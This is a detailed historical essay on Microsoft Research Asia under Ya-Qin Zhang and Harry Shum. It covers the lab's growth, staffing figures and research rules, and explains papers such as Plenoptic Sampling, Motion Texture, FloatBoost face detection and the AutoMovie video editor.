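# Microsoft Research Asia under Ya-Qin Zhang and Harry Shum, 2000 to 2007

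## How the lab was run and how it grew

Microsoft Research Asia is Microsoft's basic research laboratory in Beijing. Its researchers publish their work and study problems whose answers may take five or ten years to reach a product, or may never reach one. The lab opened in November 1998 as Microsoft Research China, the company's second research lab outside the United States after one in Cambridge, England. At the opening, Microsoft promised the lab an estimated $80 million over six years and hoped to expand its staff from five to 100 (Microsoft 1998). The lab was meant to adapt computing to the Chinese market, where most people did not write in Roman letters. Its founding director, the speech-recognition scientist Kai-Fu Lee, named speech, vision, graphics, natural language and multimedia as its first research areas.

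Researchers in much of computer science build their reputations on papers at a few annual conferences that reject most submissions, rather than on journal articles as in most sciences. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs many of these conferences and also gives the Turing Award, the closest thing the field has to a Nobel Prize. Before 2000, Chinese scholars published fewer than 15 papers a year at ACM conferences, under 0.5 percent of the total, according to *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang 2016), a feature in the Chinese magazine People that Jeffrey Ding translated into English. Wang gives no source for the count, so it is a rough baseline. Harry Shum, one of the lab's first researchers and later its director, told BusinessWeek in early 2006 that hardly anyone had thought first-class research was possible in Beijing, and that he had not thought so either (Einhorn,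 *Tech's Faster Boat to China*).

### The directors

Lee stayed for two years. In 2000 Microsoft promoted him to vice president at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and Ya-Qin Zhang took over. Zhang had entered university in China at 12 and was running a laboratory at Sarnoff, in New Jersey, when Lee recruited him as chief scientist. The handover was complete by September 2000, when the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology announced a joint lab with Microsoft (HKUST, 2000). Zhang signed for Microsoft as managing director, and Shum was already assistant managing director.

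Early in Zhang's directorship, the lab was renamed Microsoft Research Asia. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 2001 or 2002, but Microsoft's own documents together point to the last weeks of 2001. In an interview with Zhang dated October 17, 2001, Microsoft (2001) still used the old name. *Milestones*, the company's timeline for China, puts the change in 2001. Microsoft (2002) described a December 2001 agreement as one between the University of Sydney and "MSR Asia", though this would be weak evidence alone, since the writer may have applied the new name to an event before the change.

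Zhang was promoted in 2004 and moved to Redmond to run the Mobile and Embedded Division, which made software for phones and handheld computers, according to *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a biography from APRICOT, an Asian internet conference. Shum succeeded him in the first half of that year; in June, MIT Technology Review (2004) was already describing Zhang as a former director of the lab. *Guanxi (The Art of Relationships)* (Buderi and Huang, 2007), a book on Microsoft in China first published in 2006, reports that Shum had two new assistant managing directors in November. They were Hsiao-Wuen Hon, a speech expert from Redmond, and Kurt Akeley, a co-founder of the graphics company Silicon Graphics.

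In 2005 Lee left Microsoft for Google, to head a research and development centre that Google was planning in China. Microsoft won an injunction that delayed the move but did not stop it. On January 18, 2006 the company combined all its Chinese research and development units into one group and brought Zhang back from Redmond to lead it. United Press International reported in *Microsoft China braces for Google* (2006) that these units had more than 800 people and that Zhang meant to hire 800 more within the year. Analysts saw the reorganisation as preparation for Google's arrival, and Wang similarly calls Zhang's return to some degree an act of "putting out the fire". By then Shum's lab had only about a quarter of Microsoft's research and development staff in China.

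Shum became chief scientist of the company's search and advertising business in early 2007. On July 26, Microsoft promoted him to corporate vice president to lead a new applied research centre for search and advertising (Microsoft, 2007). Microsoft Research Asia announced Hon as the next director on October 30, so Shum's directorship ended between those two dates. He was the third director in a row to leave Beijing for a vice presidency, and the staff said the lab must have very good feng shui. Hon also became a vice president, but he stayed and ran the lab for 14 years.

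### Staff, interns and papers

Almost every figure for the lab's size comes from Microsoft, and the company's figures were not always consistent. On November 3, 2003, just before the lab's fifth anniversary, Microsoft (2003) announced that the lab had grown to 170 researchers. A day later, Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003) put the number at 150. The same article said that "more than 750" papers came to more than four per researcher, which suggests the calculation used the larger number, since 750 papers would be 4.4 each for 170 researchers but five each for 150. However, Technology Review also reported 150 "full-time researchers" half a year later, and the extra 20 may not have been full-time.

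The best sources for the number of interns are Buderi and Huang, who heard Shum give a total in a speech, and Taft's interview with Shum for the trade magazine eWEEK, *A Microsoft Man on a Mission in China* (2006). The last row of the table comes from Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia, Cloud Computing* (2008) and serves only as an end point, a year after Shum left.

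| Date | Staff | Interns | Papers since 1998 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 5 employees | | | Microsoft |
| October 2001 | about 100 researchers | | | Microsoft |
| October 2002 | about 100 full-time researchers | over 200 so far, all doctoral students | over 500 | Microsoft |
| November 3, 2003 | 170 researchers | | over 750 | Microsoft |
| November 4, 2003 | 150 researchers | | over 750 | Microsoft |
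| June 2004 | 150 full-time researchers | 200-odd at a time | | MIT Technology Review |
| November 2004 | nearly 500, with the Advanced Technology Center | 1,500 so far, some 300 at a time | | Buderi and Huang |
| January 2006 | | over 2,000 so far | | Taft |
| Early 2006 | 200 people, 40 of them from overseas | | | Einhorn |
| November 2008 | about 350 researchers and engineers | 2,500 so far | some 3,000 | Xconomy |

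The research staff reached 100 within three years, stayed there for a year, grew by half or more in 2003 and was near 200 at the start of 2006. The figure of "nearly 500" for November 2004 also includes the Advanced Technology Center, the engineering division that Ya-Qin Zhang had opened a year earlier to turn research into product code. The center had about 100 people, and its head, Hongjiang Zhang, said it would double by mid-2005 and so outgrow the lab. The lab must therefore have had fewer than 200 people and the two together fewer than 300, so the rest of the 500 must have been interns. The figure of 350 for 2008 also includes engineers, so it is not evidence that the number of researchers nearly doubled after 2006.

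The intern totals are also hard to reconcile. They rise by about 500 in the 14 months to January 2006 and then by only another 500 in nearly three years, although Microsoft (2008) counted about 350 interns in the building at a time. Unless interns had begun to stay for two years, one of these totals is out of date or was counted differently.

The figures for papers are more reliable. The lab added about 250 papers in the year to November 2003, and an average of 450 a year over the next five years. These figures are not directly comparable with the baseline of 15, because the lab counted papers in journals and at conferences of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as well as those at ACM conferences. Microsoft did not say how many of the 250 were ACM papers. If even one in ten was, a single lab of about 150 people was publishing more at ACM conferences than the whole country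 had before 2000.

### Rules for researchers

Zhang laid down what Wang calls "army rules". Researchers could publish only in the top five international conferences and journals, and he wanted them to stay out of Chinese prize competitions and the selection process for the national academies. At Chinese universities at the time, scholars could advance by collecting papers in any journal that the big citation indexes covered, and Zhang feared that his researchers would pick up the habit and do second-rate work. Zhou Ming, a language researcher who had taught at Tsinghua University for eight years, described to Wang the kind of work the rule was meant to prevent, which passes an evaluation, wins a second-class national prize and is then shelved.

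The lab's managers judged the research themselves. Wen Jirong, who worked under Hongjiang Zhang in the multimedia group, told Wang that the people in charge were all scientists who knew the research in detail. He said they could tell when one researcher's single paper in two or three years was worth more than another's many papers. Wen thought this was simple to describe but that most companies and institutes couldn't do it.

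There is some tension here, since the lab counted papers all the time. Microsoft put the running total in its press releases, and Shum opened a 2004 meeting of the lab's outside advisers with its acceptances at leading conferences. When the graphics group got its first paper into SIGGRAPH, the main graphics conference, Zhang half-jokingly asked for exponential growth. The two practices are compatible if the count applied to the lab and not to individuals, which seems to have been the idea. Zhang wrote in an internal article that papers were not the final goal, and that nobody remembers how many Bell Labs produced, only the laser and the semiconductor. But a young researcher whose director cared that much about acceptances would still have felt pressure to publish. The people who described the system to Wang had done well under it and were looking back more than ten years, so their accounts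 are better evidence of what the rules were than of how they felt to someone whose papers kept failing.

Most of those young researchers were new PhDs from Chinese universities. By the end of 1999 nearly 20 scientists had come back from overseas, and the leaders among them built groups from these graduates. The students were very good, but their writing was poor, and Shum "wanted to cry" when he read their theses. They wrote long openings that didn't reach the point, passed quickly over their experimental results, and made many mistakes in English. A paper might go through dozens of revisions. Hongjiang Zhang had Wen report to him in person every week, and once lost his temper at a student who had accepted all his corrections in Microsoft Word without looking at them. In return, the researchers were well supplied. One manager remembered asking Lee for eight new machines and getting them on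 the spot, while a friend at a Hong Kong university had waited half a year for a grant to buy one.

Shum told Taft that this arrangement began as a necessity. Senior people, "whether its American, Canadian or Chinese", did not want to move to Beijing with a family, he said, so the lab made do with a few leaders and many young people, and this turned out to work. Lee had met the same resistance in 1998. Chinese scientists in America told him that he was Taiwanese and did not understand the mainland, and that they would not have gone so far to do research if conditions at home had been any good. Hongjiang Zhang, who did come, sold his house in California and moved into an apartment a quarter of its size, where his two sons shared a bunk bed. In 2004 the researchers' average age was still about 30. The arrival of Hon and Akeley that year suggests that senior people were becoming easier to recruit,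 although Hon already worked for Microsoft and had helped with the first recruiting.

### What the lab worked on

Zhang added wireless and network technologies to Lee's list of research areas. In October 2001 the list also included multimedia, information processing, and user interfaces, and by November 2003 Zhang was naming graphics alongside multimedia. Buderi and Huang connect the wireless and networking work with his long interest in China's mobile-phone market, which was growing faster than its computer market. At an open day in 2002 he showed video streaming over wireless networks and a system that kept a personal web service running as its user moved between wireless networks. His 2004 promotion put him in charge of the Microsoft division that could sell this kind of technology.

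Shum kept nearly all of these research areas. At the advisers' meeting in November 2004, they were user interfaces, wireless networks, multimedia, graphics and search. In January 2006, he described them to Taft as the human-computer interface (where he put speech, handwriting and Asian languages), digital media, digital entertainment, systems and networking, and web search with data mining. Most of the differences are in the labels, but search was new. Shum said the work on it had begun a year and a half before the interview, in mid-2004, around the time he took charge.

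### The universities

The lab depended on Chinese universities for recruits and on the goodwill of the Ministry of Education, and it spent money to secure both. In 2000 it set up joint laboratories with Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and HKUST. Its fellowships gave doctoral students a monthly stipend, a summer internship and a trip each year to an international conference. By October 2002, 59 students had received fellowships, and 30 of the lab's researchers were guest professors, who supervised students at their host universities. In 2003 Microsoft said that 20 percent of the lab's budget went to university research, and that this covered work outside the company's own interests.

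The largest programme was the Great Wall Plan, agreed with the Ministry of Education in June 2002. Microsoft committed 200 million yuan over three years, or about $8 million a year at the exchange rate of the time, for teaching and basic research in computer science. The money was a mixture of investment, sponsorship and donations. It can hardly have come out of the lab's 20 percent, since the 1998 pledge had given the lab an average of only about $13 million a year. Part of the Great Wall money helped 35 new software colleges that the government had decided to open. Shum told Taft that the first phase was finished and that the two sides had signed for a second at the end of 2005.

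### The witnesses

In June 2004 Technology Review put the lab on its cover as "The World's Hottest Computer Lab". The editor in chief, Robert Buderi, had visited three dozen corporate laboratories, and in a letter in the same issue he asked why head office had not forgotten this one, as it tends to forget foreign labs. He pointed to the lab's size, with more than $80 million, 150 researchers and 200-odd interns, and to its success in winning over Chinese officials and academics. Beijing also led the company's work in several fields, including graphics and wireless multimedia, whereas he had seen at least three foreign labs fail as "bit players". But he called the promotion of Lee and Zhang to Redmond the lab's "secret sauce". It encouraged everyone who stayed behind and gave the lab friends near the product groups, and he could not remember seeing it happen at any other foreign lab. His argument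 is a good one, and he had real grounds for comparison, but one of his two examples, Lee, was at Google a year later.

Buderi then wrote *Guanxi* with Gregory Huang, who had been a senior writer at the magazine and also wrote the 2008 Xconomy article. The three sources are therefore closer to one account than to three independent ones, though the writers had remarkable access, including to a closed meeting of the lab's advisers. Publishers Weekly's *Guanxi (the Art of Relationships)* (2006), a short trade review, called the book "a hymn praising Microsoft's foresight", and its reviewer was not much impressed by the inventions described. That complaint about the book has some merit. Buderi and Huang present a "historic agreement" of November 2004 with the Ministry of Education to create joint labs at four universities. The ministry's signature may have been new, but HKUST and Microsoft had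 already counted joint labs at the same four universities in September 2000.

Microsoft's press releases are the best source for dates and for what the company was counting at a given time, but they are no use for anything that went wrong. Wang wrote for a general magazine with no stake in Microsoft, and is the only one of these writers to discuss at length why people later left. But Wang relied on the memories of former directors and staff, which change over time. In *Guanxi*, Shum jokes that China has gone from manufacturing shoes and socks to manufacturing MIT students, but in Wang's article the line is Hongjiang Zhang's. Taft and Einhorn were outsiders passing on what Shum told them.

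Ya-Qin Zhang left Microsoft to become president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and is now a professor at Tsinghua University, where he founded an institute that does AI research with industry. Shum led product development for Microsoft's search engine Bing and then the company's AI and research group, until March 2020. Microsoft's profile of him, *Harry Shum*, now lists him as an emeritus researcher. Hongjiang Zhang ran the Chinese software company Kingsoft until the end of 2016 and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

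## Graphics and computer vision: the drive to publish at SIGGRAPH

Shum worked on both computer graphics, which makes images from data, and computer vision, which extracts data from images. He wanted his group to prove itself at SIGGRAPH, where few scholars from mainland China had ever published. In 1999 he recruited Baining Guo, a mathematician by training who was working at Intel, and told him that if they were successful they could publish one SIGGRAPH paper a year. "At the time, that was a big goal", Guo told Knies in *Microsoft Research Asia's Guo Discusses the Future of Graphics*, an interview for the lab's tenth anniversary. According to Wang, Shum also told his researchers, "Catch up to MIT!"

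Most of these researchers were the new PhDs whose drafts needed dozens of revisions. Xin Tong, who had come from Tsinghua, saw the animated slides at his first conference abroad and realised that his own were "so crude". Shum's wife helped to correct the English in the papers, and said that he had not come home on time since they moved to Beijing. Before a deadline the group more or less lived in the office. The researcher Ying-Qing Xu told Wang that they shut the door and thought only about the problem, like a pack of wolves that had seen meat. The lab's five quilts were not enough for the people working late, so researchers slept on the sofas in their clothes while their programs ran. At 3 a.m. they had a snack, ordered through a program that Xu had written.

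The first acceptance came in 2000. Tong remembers Shum rushing over with the news, and then Ya-Qin Zhang coming to shake hands and half-jokingly predicting one paper that year, two the next and eight by 2003.

### Counting the papers

| Year | Papers from Beijing | Zhang's forecast | Source for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 1 | Wang |
| 2001 | no figure | 2 | |
| 2002 | at least 2 | | Knies, and "Motion Texture", described below |
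| 2003 | 7 | 8 | Wang |
| 2004 | 5 of 80 | | Shum, in Buderi and Huang |
| 2005 | 9, about 10 percent of the total | | Wang |

The lab had seven papers at the conference in 2003, one fewer than Zhang had forecast. Wang reports that this put it among the world's top two institutions there, alongside MIT. Wang then skips to the nine papers of 2005, omitting 2004, when the number fell to five. With numbers this small, a few reviewers' decisions may explain the drop, but growth was less steady than it looks in the article.

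In November 2004, Shum told the lab's outside advisers that it had five papers at SIGGRAPH and seven at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval. Buderi and Huang add that no other lab or department came close to these numbers, but this is wrong for graphics. SIGGRAPH's *Advance Program* (2004) lists five papers with Stanford authors on the last day alone, and four from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany over the last two days. The Beijing lab had two on those two days, one on turning video into cartoons and one on editing three-dimensional models. The claim may still be true of the two conferences combined.

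Microsoft's own publicity in 2004 gave a larger number because it covered more than Beijing. According to *Microsoft Research to Present Graphics Breakthroughs at SIGGRAPH* (2004), the company's labs in Beijing, Cambridge and Redmond presented 12 papers, nine of them with universities. This was nearly 15 percent of the programme and more than any other organisation had. The 12 include Beijing's five, but the labs shared some papers. The cartoon paper, "Video Tooning", had two authors in Beijing, one elsewhere in Microsoft Research and one at the University of Washington. The programme lists seven Microsoft papers on the last two days, so if Shum's count is right, Beijing had three of the remaining five.

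The seven SIGGRAPH papers Microsoft announced in 2002 also came from Microsoft Research as a whole, so Beijing's share was between two and seven.

If the lab's nine papers were about 10 percent of the conference in 2005, SIGGRAPH accepted about 90, so Wang's statement that it took only 30 or 40 a year cannot be right for this period. Nine was still a remarkable number for a lab that had once hoped for one. An American professor called Shum at the time and asked how it had gone. When Shum told him, the professor was silent for a couple of seconds, said that others would hate Shum, and hung up.

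### How many photographs are enough

*Plenoptic Sampling*, published by Chai, Tong and colleagues at SIGGRAPH 2000, showed how many photographs of a scene a computer needs to render it from new viewpoints. It was almost certainly the lab's first SIGGRAPH paper. Wang does not name the first paper, but Tong, who remembers its acceptance, was one of the four authors of *Plenoptic Sampling*, and Zhang had forecast no more than one paper that year. Shum had already published at SIGGRAPH in 1999, with Li-Wei He.

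Traditionally, a computer draws a scene by building a geometric model of it and calculating how the model would look. Image-based rendering starts from photographs instead. Chai and colleagues studied a version called a light field, in which the cameras stand in a regular grid on a plane. To draw the view from a new position, the software works out which ray of light would reach each pixel, finds photographs that recorded nearly the same ray, and blends their colours. This method needs no model of the scene, but it takes a great many photographs. If the cameras are too far apart, the blended picture shows double edges. Designers avoided this by taking far more photographs than necessary, because there was little research on the minimum number needed.

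The answer depends on depth. If two neighbouring cameras are a distance Δ apart and have focal length *f*, a point at depth *z* moves by *f*Δ/*z* from one photograph to the other. Near points move a lot and distant points hardly at all. To blend the two photographs, the software must line them up, and for this it has to assume a depth. If it assumes a single depth for the whole scene, points at that depth line up exactly and all others are slightly off. The best choice lies midway between the nearest depth, *z*₁, and the farthest, *z*₂, when one measures in 1/*z* and not in *z*. The nearest and farthest points are then equally far out of line, by *f*Δ(1/*z*₁ − 1/*z*₂)/2. The picture stays clean as long as this error is no more than the width of one pixel, *p*, which gives the largest spacing:

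Δ = 2*p* / [ *f* (1/*z*₁ − 1/*z*₂) ]

Chai and colleagues write the formula as Δ = 1 / [ *K* *f* (1/*z*₁ − 1/*z*₂) ], where *K* is the highest frequency in the images, a measure of how fine the smallest detail is. When the pixels set the limit, *K* is 1/(2*p*) and the two versions of the formula are the same. A scene with little fine texture has a lower *K*, so the cameras can be farther apart.

Their main derivation uses Fourier analysis, which breaks an image down into waves of different frequencies. They took the same line of pixels from each camera in a row and stacked these lines into one image, in which each point of the scene traces a straight line whose slope depends on its depth. In the Fourier transform of this image, a flat scene at one depth becomes a single line through the centre, and a scene with many depths fills a wedge between the lines for the nearest and farthest depths.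 Photographing from separate positions creates repeated copies of the wedge, which are closer together when the cameras are farther apart. Double edges appear when the copies overlap, and the formula gives the widest camera spacing that avoids this.

The shape of the scene between its nearest and farthest points therefore makes no difference. When Chai and colleagues put a tilted plane, and then a curved surface, between two flat planes, the pattern inside the wedge changed a good deal, but the wedge's edges did not move.

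In one of their test scenes, called Table, the focal length was 350, a pixel was 2.43 wide, and depths ran from 363 to 3,235, all in the units of the data. The maximum distance between adjacent cameras is two pixel widths divided by the product of the focal length and the difference in inverse depth. That is 4.86 / [350 × (1/363 − 1/3,235)], or about 5.67 units. The camera plane was about 700 units across, so covering it at that spacing takes 124 × 124 photographs, or 15,376.

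The software needs fewer photographs if it also has a rough depth for each point, given as one of eight layers. This takes only three bits per point. Each layer covers an eighth of the range of 1/*z*, and the software can line up each layer separately. The cameras can then be eight times as far apart, about 45 units, which reduces the number of photographs from 15,376 to 256 (16 × 16).

The tests agreed with the formula. Conventional rendering of Table from 48 × 48 photographs left double images at the edge of a wall, while 16 × 16 photographs with eight layers did not. For a model of a head with only 2 × 2 photographs, the formula gave about 12 layers. Four, eight and ten layers left visible flaws, 12 did not, and 24 looked no better than 12. Chai and colleagues judged the results by eye, and they published no test of their formulas for depths known only with some error, as is usual in a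 real scene.

Chai and colleagues also assumed that every surface is matte, so that a point has the same colour from every direction. They expected shiny surfaces, which break this assumption, to need more photographs. A later study, *Light field sampling*, found that more are often needed for surfaces that are not matte and for scenes where objects hide one another. The formula is therefore a good guide for simple scenes, but it underestimates the number of photographs needed for a room full of glass and furniture.

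### Dancers and water

*Motion texture* (2002), by Li, Tianshu Wang and Shum, described a statistical method for generating dance from motion capture, a recording of how a real dancer's body moves. The program divided the recording into a small set of short movements, called textons. For each texton it learned a linear dynamic system, a rule for calculating the next pose from the current one with some random variation. It also learned a table of how likely each texton was to follow each of the others. The program could then generate new dancing that was statistically like the original by moving from texton to texton according to the table. An animator could change the details of one movement through its rule, or the choreography through the table.

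The idea is very close to one in a story that Xu told the journalist Wang. Lee had taken the group to a Xinjiang restaurant near Xidan, in central Beijing, where a boy danced on the stage. Shum remarked to Xu that the boy had been dancing for a long time but was only combining about eight movements. They spent about a year working on whether a computer could put such a dance together, and whether it could find the eight movements if it were given the dance.

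The SIGGRAPH paper "Motion Texture" probably began at that dinner, though nobody in the article says which paper came out of it. Xu is not an author of that paper, but he co-wrote its sister paper with Wang, Zheng and colleagues. *Motion texture for dynamic sequence synthesis* describes the same model in almost the same words. The dates also fit, since Lee left Beijing in 2000.

Guo was interested in how surfaces look. For years, fast graphics programs had calculated the shade at a few points of a surface and filled in the rest by averaging. New graphics chips could run a small program for every pixel, but researchers had to work out what that program should calculate when light enters a material, scatters inside it and comes out somewhere else. In 2001 Guo started a second graphics group, and at SIGGRAPH in 2002 he published a method for textures whose appearance changes with the direction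 of the light and of the viewer. He told Knies that at least a third of the lab's graphics papers were about such problems.

Some of the graphics work reached the public through Halo, a series of games for Microsoft's Xbox console. The lab developed a method of drawing water that was used throughout Halo 2. For Halo 3 it added rivers and streams that splashed when players jumped in. Guo called the lab's technology "the cornerstone of the game engine", but he was the lab's assistant managing director at the time and was speaking to a Microsoft editor. The game's developers may have disagreed.

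### Finding faces

About three quarters of the faces in home photographs are not looking straight at the camera, according to research from 1999, but the fast face detectors of the time could only find faces that were. In *Statistical Learning of Multi-view Face Detection* (2002), Li, Zhu and colleagues built what they called the first real-time detector for faces turned to any angle between left and right profile. Stan Li, the first author, was a face recognition specialist at the lab, and his co-authors included Shum and Hongjiang Zhang.

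The program moves a square window to every position in the image, at every size, and checks whether each window contains a face. A single photograph produces a vast number of windows, and nearly all of them contain no face.

The program bases its decision on differences in brightness. It adds up the pixel values in two or three rectangles inside the window and compares the totals. The area around the eyes, for instance, is usually darker than the cheeks. A window of 20 × 20 pixels has 291,345 features of this kind, but each is quick to calculate. The program first makes a table that holds, for every pixel, the sum of all the pixel values above it and to its left. It can then get the total for any rectangle from four entries.

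No single feature is enough to recognise a face, so the program learns to combine many by a method called boosting. It starts from thousands of examples of faces and non-faces and picks the feature that separates them best. It then gives more weight to the examples that this feature misclassified, picks the feature that does best with the new weights, and repeats. Each feature contributes a score, which is higher when the feature's value is more common among faces than among non-faces. If the total exceeds a threshold, the program reports a face.

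AdaBoost, the standard version of the method, never drops a feature, even if later choices have made it useless. Li and colleagues' version, FloatBoost, checks after each addition whether removing a feature would give a lower error than it had previously achieved with that smaller number of features. If so, it removes the feature and learns the later ones again.

Calculating thousands of features for every window would still take too long, so the detector uses a cascade. The first stage makes a quick, simple check that rejects most of the windows, and only the rest go on to slower, stricter stages. To deal with turned heads, the detector has three levels. The top level covers all the angles together, and the bottom level has seven detectors for narrow ranges. The program then merges the results from those seven. For heads tilted towards a shoulder, it also searches copies of the image rotated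 by 30 degrees each way.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on a standard set of 125 images with 481 faces, nearly all seen from the front. Changing a detector's threshold to find more faces also produces more false alarms, so they compared detectors at the same number of false alarms.

| Detector | Features | Faces found with 10 false alarms | Faces found with 31 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
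| FloatBoost | 2,546 | 83.6% | 90.2% |
| AdaBoost, with the same size of window | 3,872 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| AdaBoost, as published by Viola and Jones in 2001 | 6,061 | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| Neural network from Carnegie Mellon University | | 83.2% | 86% |

FloatBoost was only slightly more accurate than AdaBoost, since one percent of 481 faces is about five faces. Its main advantage was that it needed a third fewer features. The full detector for all angles took 200 milliseconds to process an image of 320 × 240 pixels on an ordinary 700 MHz processor, whereas an earlier detector for turned faces took a minute. There is much less evidence for its accuracy on turned faces, because Li and colleagues tried it on 208 images with 347 faces in profile but published only sample pictures and no detection rate.

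In the same year a Microsoft product group wanted to put face detection into Windows, and the lab had two teams compete to supply it. This account comes from *我所知道的张磊* ("The Zhang Lei I Know"), a profile published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone in October 2026. Stan Li led one team, under Shum, and was the clear favourite. Bill Gates had just demonstrated Li's face recognition system, Eye-CU, at a company technology fair with a CNN reporter present. Lei Zhang, who led the other team, had finished his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2001 and worked on image search in Hongjiang Zhang's group. He had three people, most of them interns, and the lab might break up his group if he lost.

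Lei Zhang first tested the existing algorithms and found that they produced about one false face for every real one. Researchers were competing on the share of faces found, but he made false alarms the main test, because a Windows user would hardly notice the difference between finding 95 and 97 percent of faces but would certainly see a box around a street lamp. He rewrote the detection code in C++ and added a tool that displayed how the program reached each decision. After three months, false alarms had fallen to 1 percent, the program was also finding more faces, and his team had won. Leiphone reports that Microsoft built the result into Windows.

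Stan Li's published figures help show what Lei Zhang meant. At the setting with 31 false alarms, roughly one detection in 15 is wrong. At the setting with ten, it is one in 40, but the program misses another 30 or so faces. A researcher would naturally quote the first setting, while a product team might well prefer the second. Neither is anywhere near Leiphone's starting figure of one wrong detection in two, which must come from harder photographs or worse algorithms. Without knowing which, it is hard to judge the improvement to 1 percent.

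Leiphone tells the story mostly from Lei Zhang's side, 24 years later, and gives no score for Stan Li's team. The two teams may have been less separate than the article suggests. It puts Zhu Long, who later founded the face recognition company Yitu, on Lei Zhang's team, but a Long Zhu is the second author of Stan Li's paper. If this is the same person, he either changed teams or worked with both. Hongjiang Zhang told Wang that he had been the first at the lab to work on face detection, and that everyone in China's face recognition companies had some connection with him.

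Shum did not hold his own team's defeat against Lei Zhang. When Shum took over the struggling Bing in 2013, Lei Zhang was the first person he thought of recruiting.

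## Multimedia: automatic film editing and the route into products

Hongjiang Zhang's multimedia group wrote software to analyse video, sound and pictures, so that a computer could find a scene or photograph that nobody had labelled. He had worked on this longer than most people in the field. According to a biography from the IT History Society, he took his doctorate in Denmark in 1991, worked at the National University of Singapore and then managed research at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Palo Alto. In 1993 he and two colleagues published a method for dividing a film into shots. According to Wang, Ya-Qin Zhang visited Hongjiang Zhang at his house in California and proposed that he come to Beijing to "make world-class multimedia things".

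Zhang's weekly one-to-one reviews frightened the young researchers. Wen Jirong told Wang that he was always anxious on his way into the office, and that the criticism went on for years. Zhang used to tell his staff that they had to prove they could do first-class research. Wang credits this strictness with the group's first breakthrough, at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2000, though Zhang's ten years in the field probably helped as much.

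The online computer science bibliography dblp lists 36 full papers for the 8th ACM Multimedia conference, held in 2000, and Hongjiang Zhang is an author of two. One predicts which pictures and sounds a web user will want next, so that the computer can fetch them early. The other describes an image search that combines keywords with the look of the pictures and improves as the user marks results right or wrong. He is also an author of a two-page description of a working search system. Two papers out of 36 is few, but Chinese scholars had published very little at ACM conferences before then.

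The lab may have had more than two papers, because dblp lists authors without their employers, and the same problem affects later years. Zhang had at least one paper at the conference in each year from 2001 to 2003 and at least two in 2004. dblp's list of his publications, *HongJiang Zhang*, has two for 2006 and one for 2007. In 2005 he chaired the conference and appeared only on a panel, but his colleagues Xian-Sheng Hua and Shipeng Li published a paper there without him. His papers therefore give a minimum for the lab. Unlike the SIGGRAPH figures for graphics, they cannot show whether the lab's total grew.

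### AutoMovie

The group's best-known product was AutoMovie, a feature of Windows Movie Maker 2 that turned raw home video into a short film set to music. The Movie Maker team already used the lab's technology to split a long video into shots, which the user could arrange by hand. Microsoft reported in November 2003 that the team had wanted for years to have the software choose and trim the shots itself.

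Hua, Lu and Zhang presented the method at ACM Multimedia in *AVE* (2003). The same team's patent application, *Systems and methods for automatically editing a video* (Google Patents, 2004), describes it in more detail. The European Patent Office gives the priority date as November 1, 2002, so Microsoft first filed for a patent about a year before the researchers published the method.

The software first cuts the footage into short segments. An amateur often leaves the camera running for minutes, and most of a long shot may be dull, so whole shots are too coarse a unit. The software calculates how much each pixel's brightness changes between neighbouring frames and averages the change over the picture. A sharp peak in this average means that something has happened, such as a sudden movement, and the software divides the shot there. It ignores peaks too close to the beginning or end of a shot,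 because cutting there would leave a segment too short to use.

The software then measures each segment's movement, camera direction and speed, and variety of colours, and checks whether anyone is speaking. It discards segments with abnormal motion or very little colour, which are probably shaky or badly lit, and scores the rest for importance. Some of the clues came from studying how amateurs film. For example, someone who pans across a scene and then holds the camera steady has probably found something interesting.

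The software also analyses the song. It slides a window of a few seconds along the recording and marks the points where the loudness varies most, which it treats as strong beats. These beats divide the song into short clips. The software estimates the "mood" of each clip from how often the beats come, so "mood" here means little more than tempo.

Choosing the footage is the hardest step. The segments should have high scores, but they should also come from all parts of the tape, or the film might show only one moment of the event. Lively footage should go with fast music. Hua and colleagues treated this as a 0-1 programming problem, in which each segment gets a 1 if it is in the film and a 0 if it is not, and the computer looks for the best combination that obeys the editing rules. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 segments from 100, too many for the computer to try them all. A year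 later, *Content and Transformation Effect Matching for Automated Home Video Editing* (Hua and Zhang, 2004) used a genetic algorithm for a similar problem. This kind of algorithm starts from a collection of trial answers, combines parts of the better ones and repeats the process many times.

Finally, the software lines up the segments with the song so that the picture changes on a strong beat. It uses long pauses in the speech to find where sentences begin and end, and avoids cutting anyone off mid-sentence.

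### How well it worked

Ian Mercer, who managed the Movie Maker product, tried AutoMovie on a very bad video that a friend had shot one holiday season. AutoMovie cut 40 minutes of children running around, dancing and sitting on Santa's knee to five minutes. To Mercer's surprise, the result concentrated on the friend's own child. The software could not identify the friend's child, but parents tend to hold the camera steady on their own child and sweep past the others, and the researchers had built in clues of this kind.

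A reviewer for the website Manifest Technology got a similar result from a 25-minute holiday tape, which was cut to three minutes and 15 seconds. The film covered the places on the trip, was steady and in focus, and seemed to include the moments when the camera had lingered on a sign long enough to read it. This is better evidence than Mercer's test, since Mercer had a product to sell, but each describes only one tape.

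The group did run a user study in 2004, but on an addition to the system. Hua and Zhang wanted the software to apply visual effects, such as slow motion or a watercolour look, to the segments that suited them. A watercolour version of a leafy, low-contrast scene is just a blur. They therefore rated each segment for effects of this kind with a formula:

suitability = *motion* × *contrast* × (1 − *texture*) + 0.25 × *displacement*

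Here *motion* is the amount of movement by objects in the picture, *texture* is the share of the picture that fine patterns cover, and *displacement* is how far the moving objects travel. For watercolour they also multiplied the first term by the variety of colours.

The researchers had the system make two sets of films from ten home videos of about 30 minutes each and ten pieces of music of about three minutes each. In one set, the system matched the effects to the footage. In the other, it applied each effect to the same number of segments but chose the segments at random. Ten people rated their satisfaction with the effects in all 20 films from 0 to 5. The matched effects averaged 3.9 and the random ones 2.3.

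That is a large difference, but random effects are easy to beat. Hua and Zhang did not include films without effects, which viewers might have preferred to either set. The study also does not show whether the system chose the right footage, which was AutoMovie's main task.

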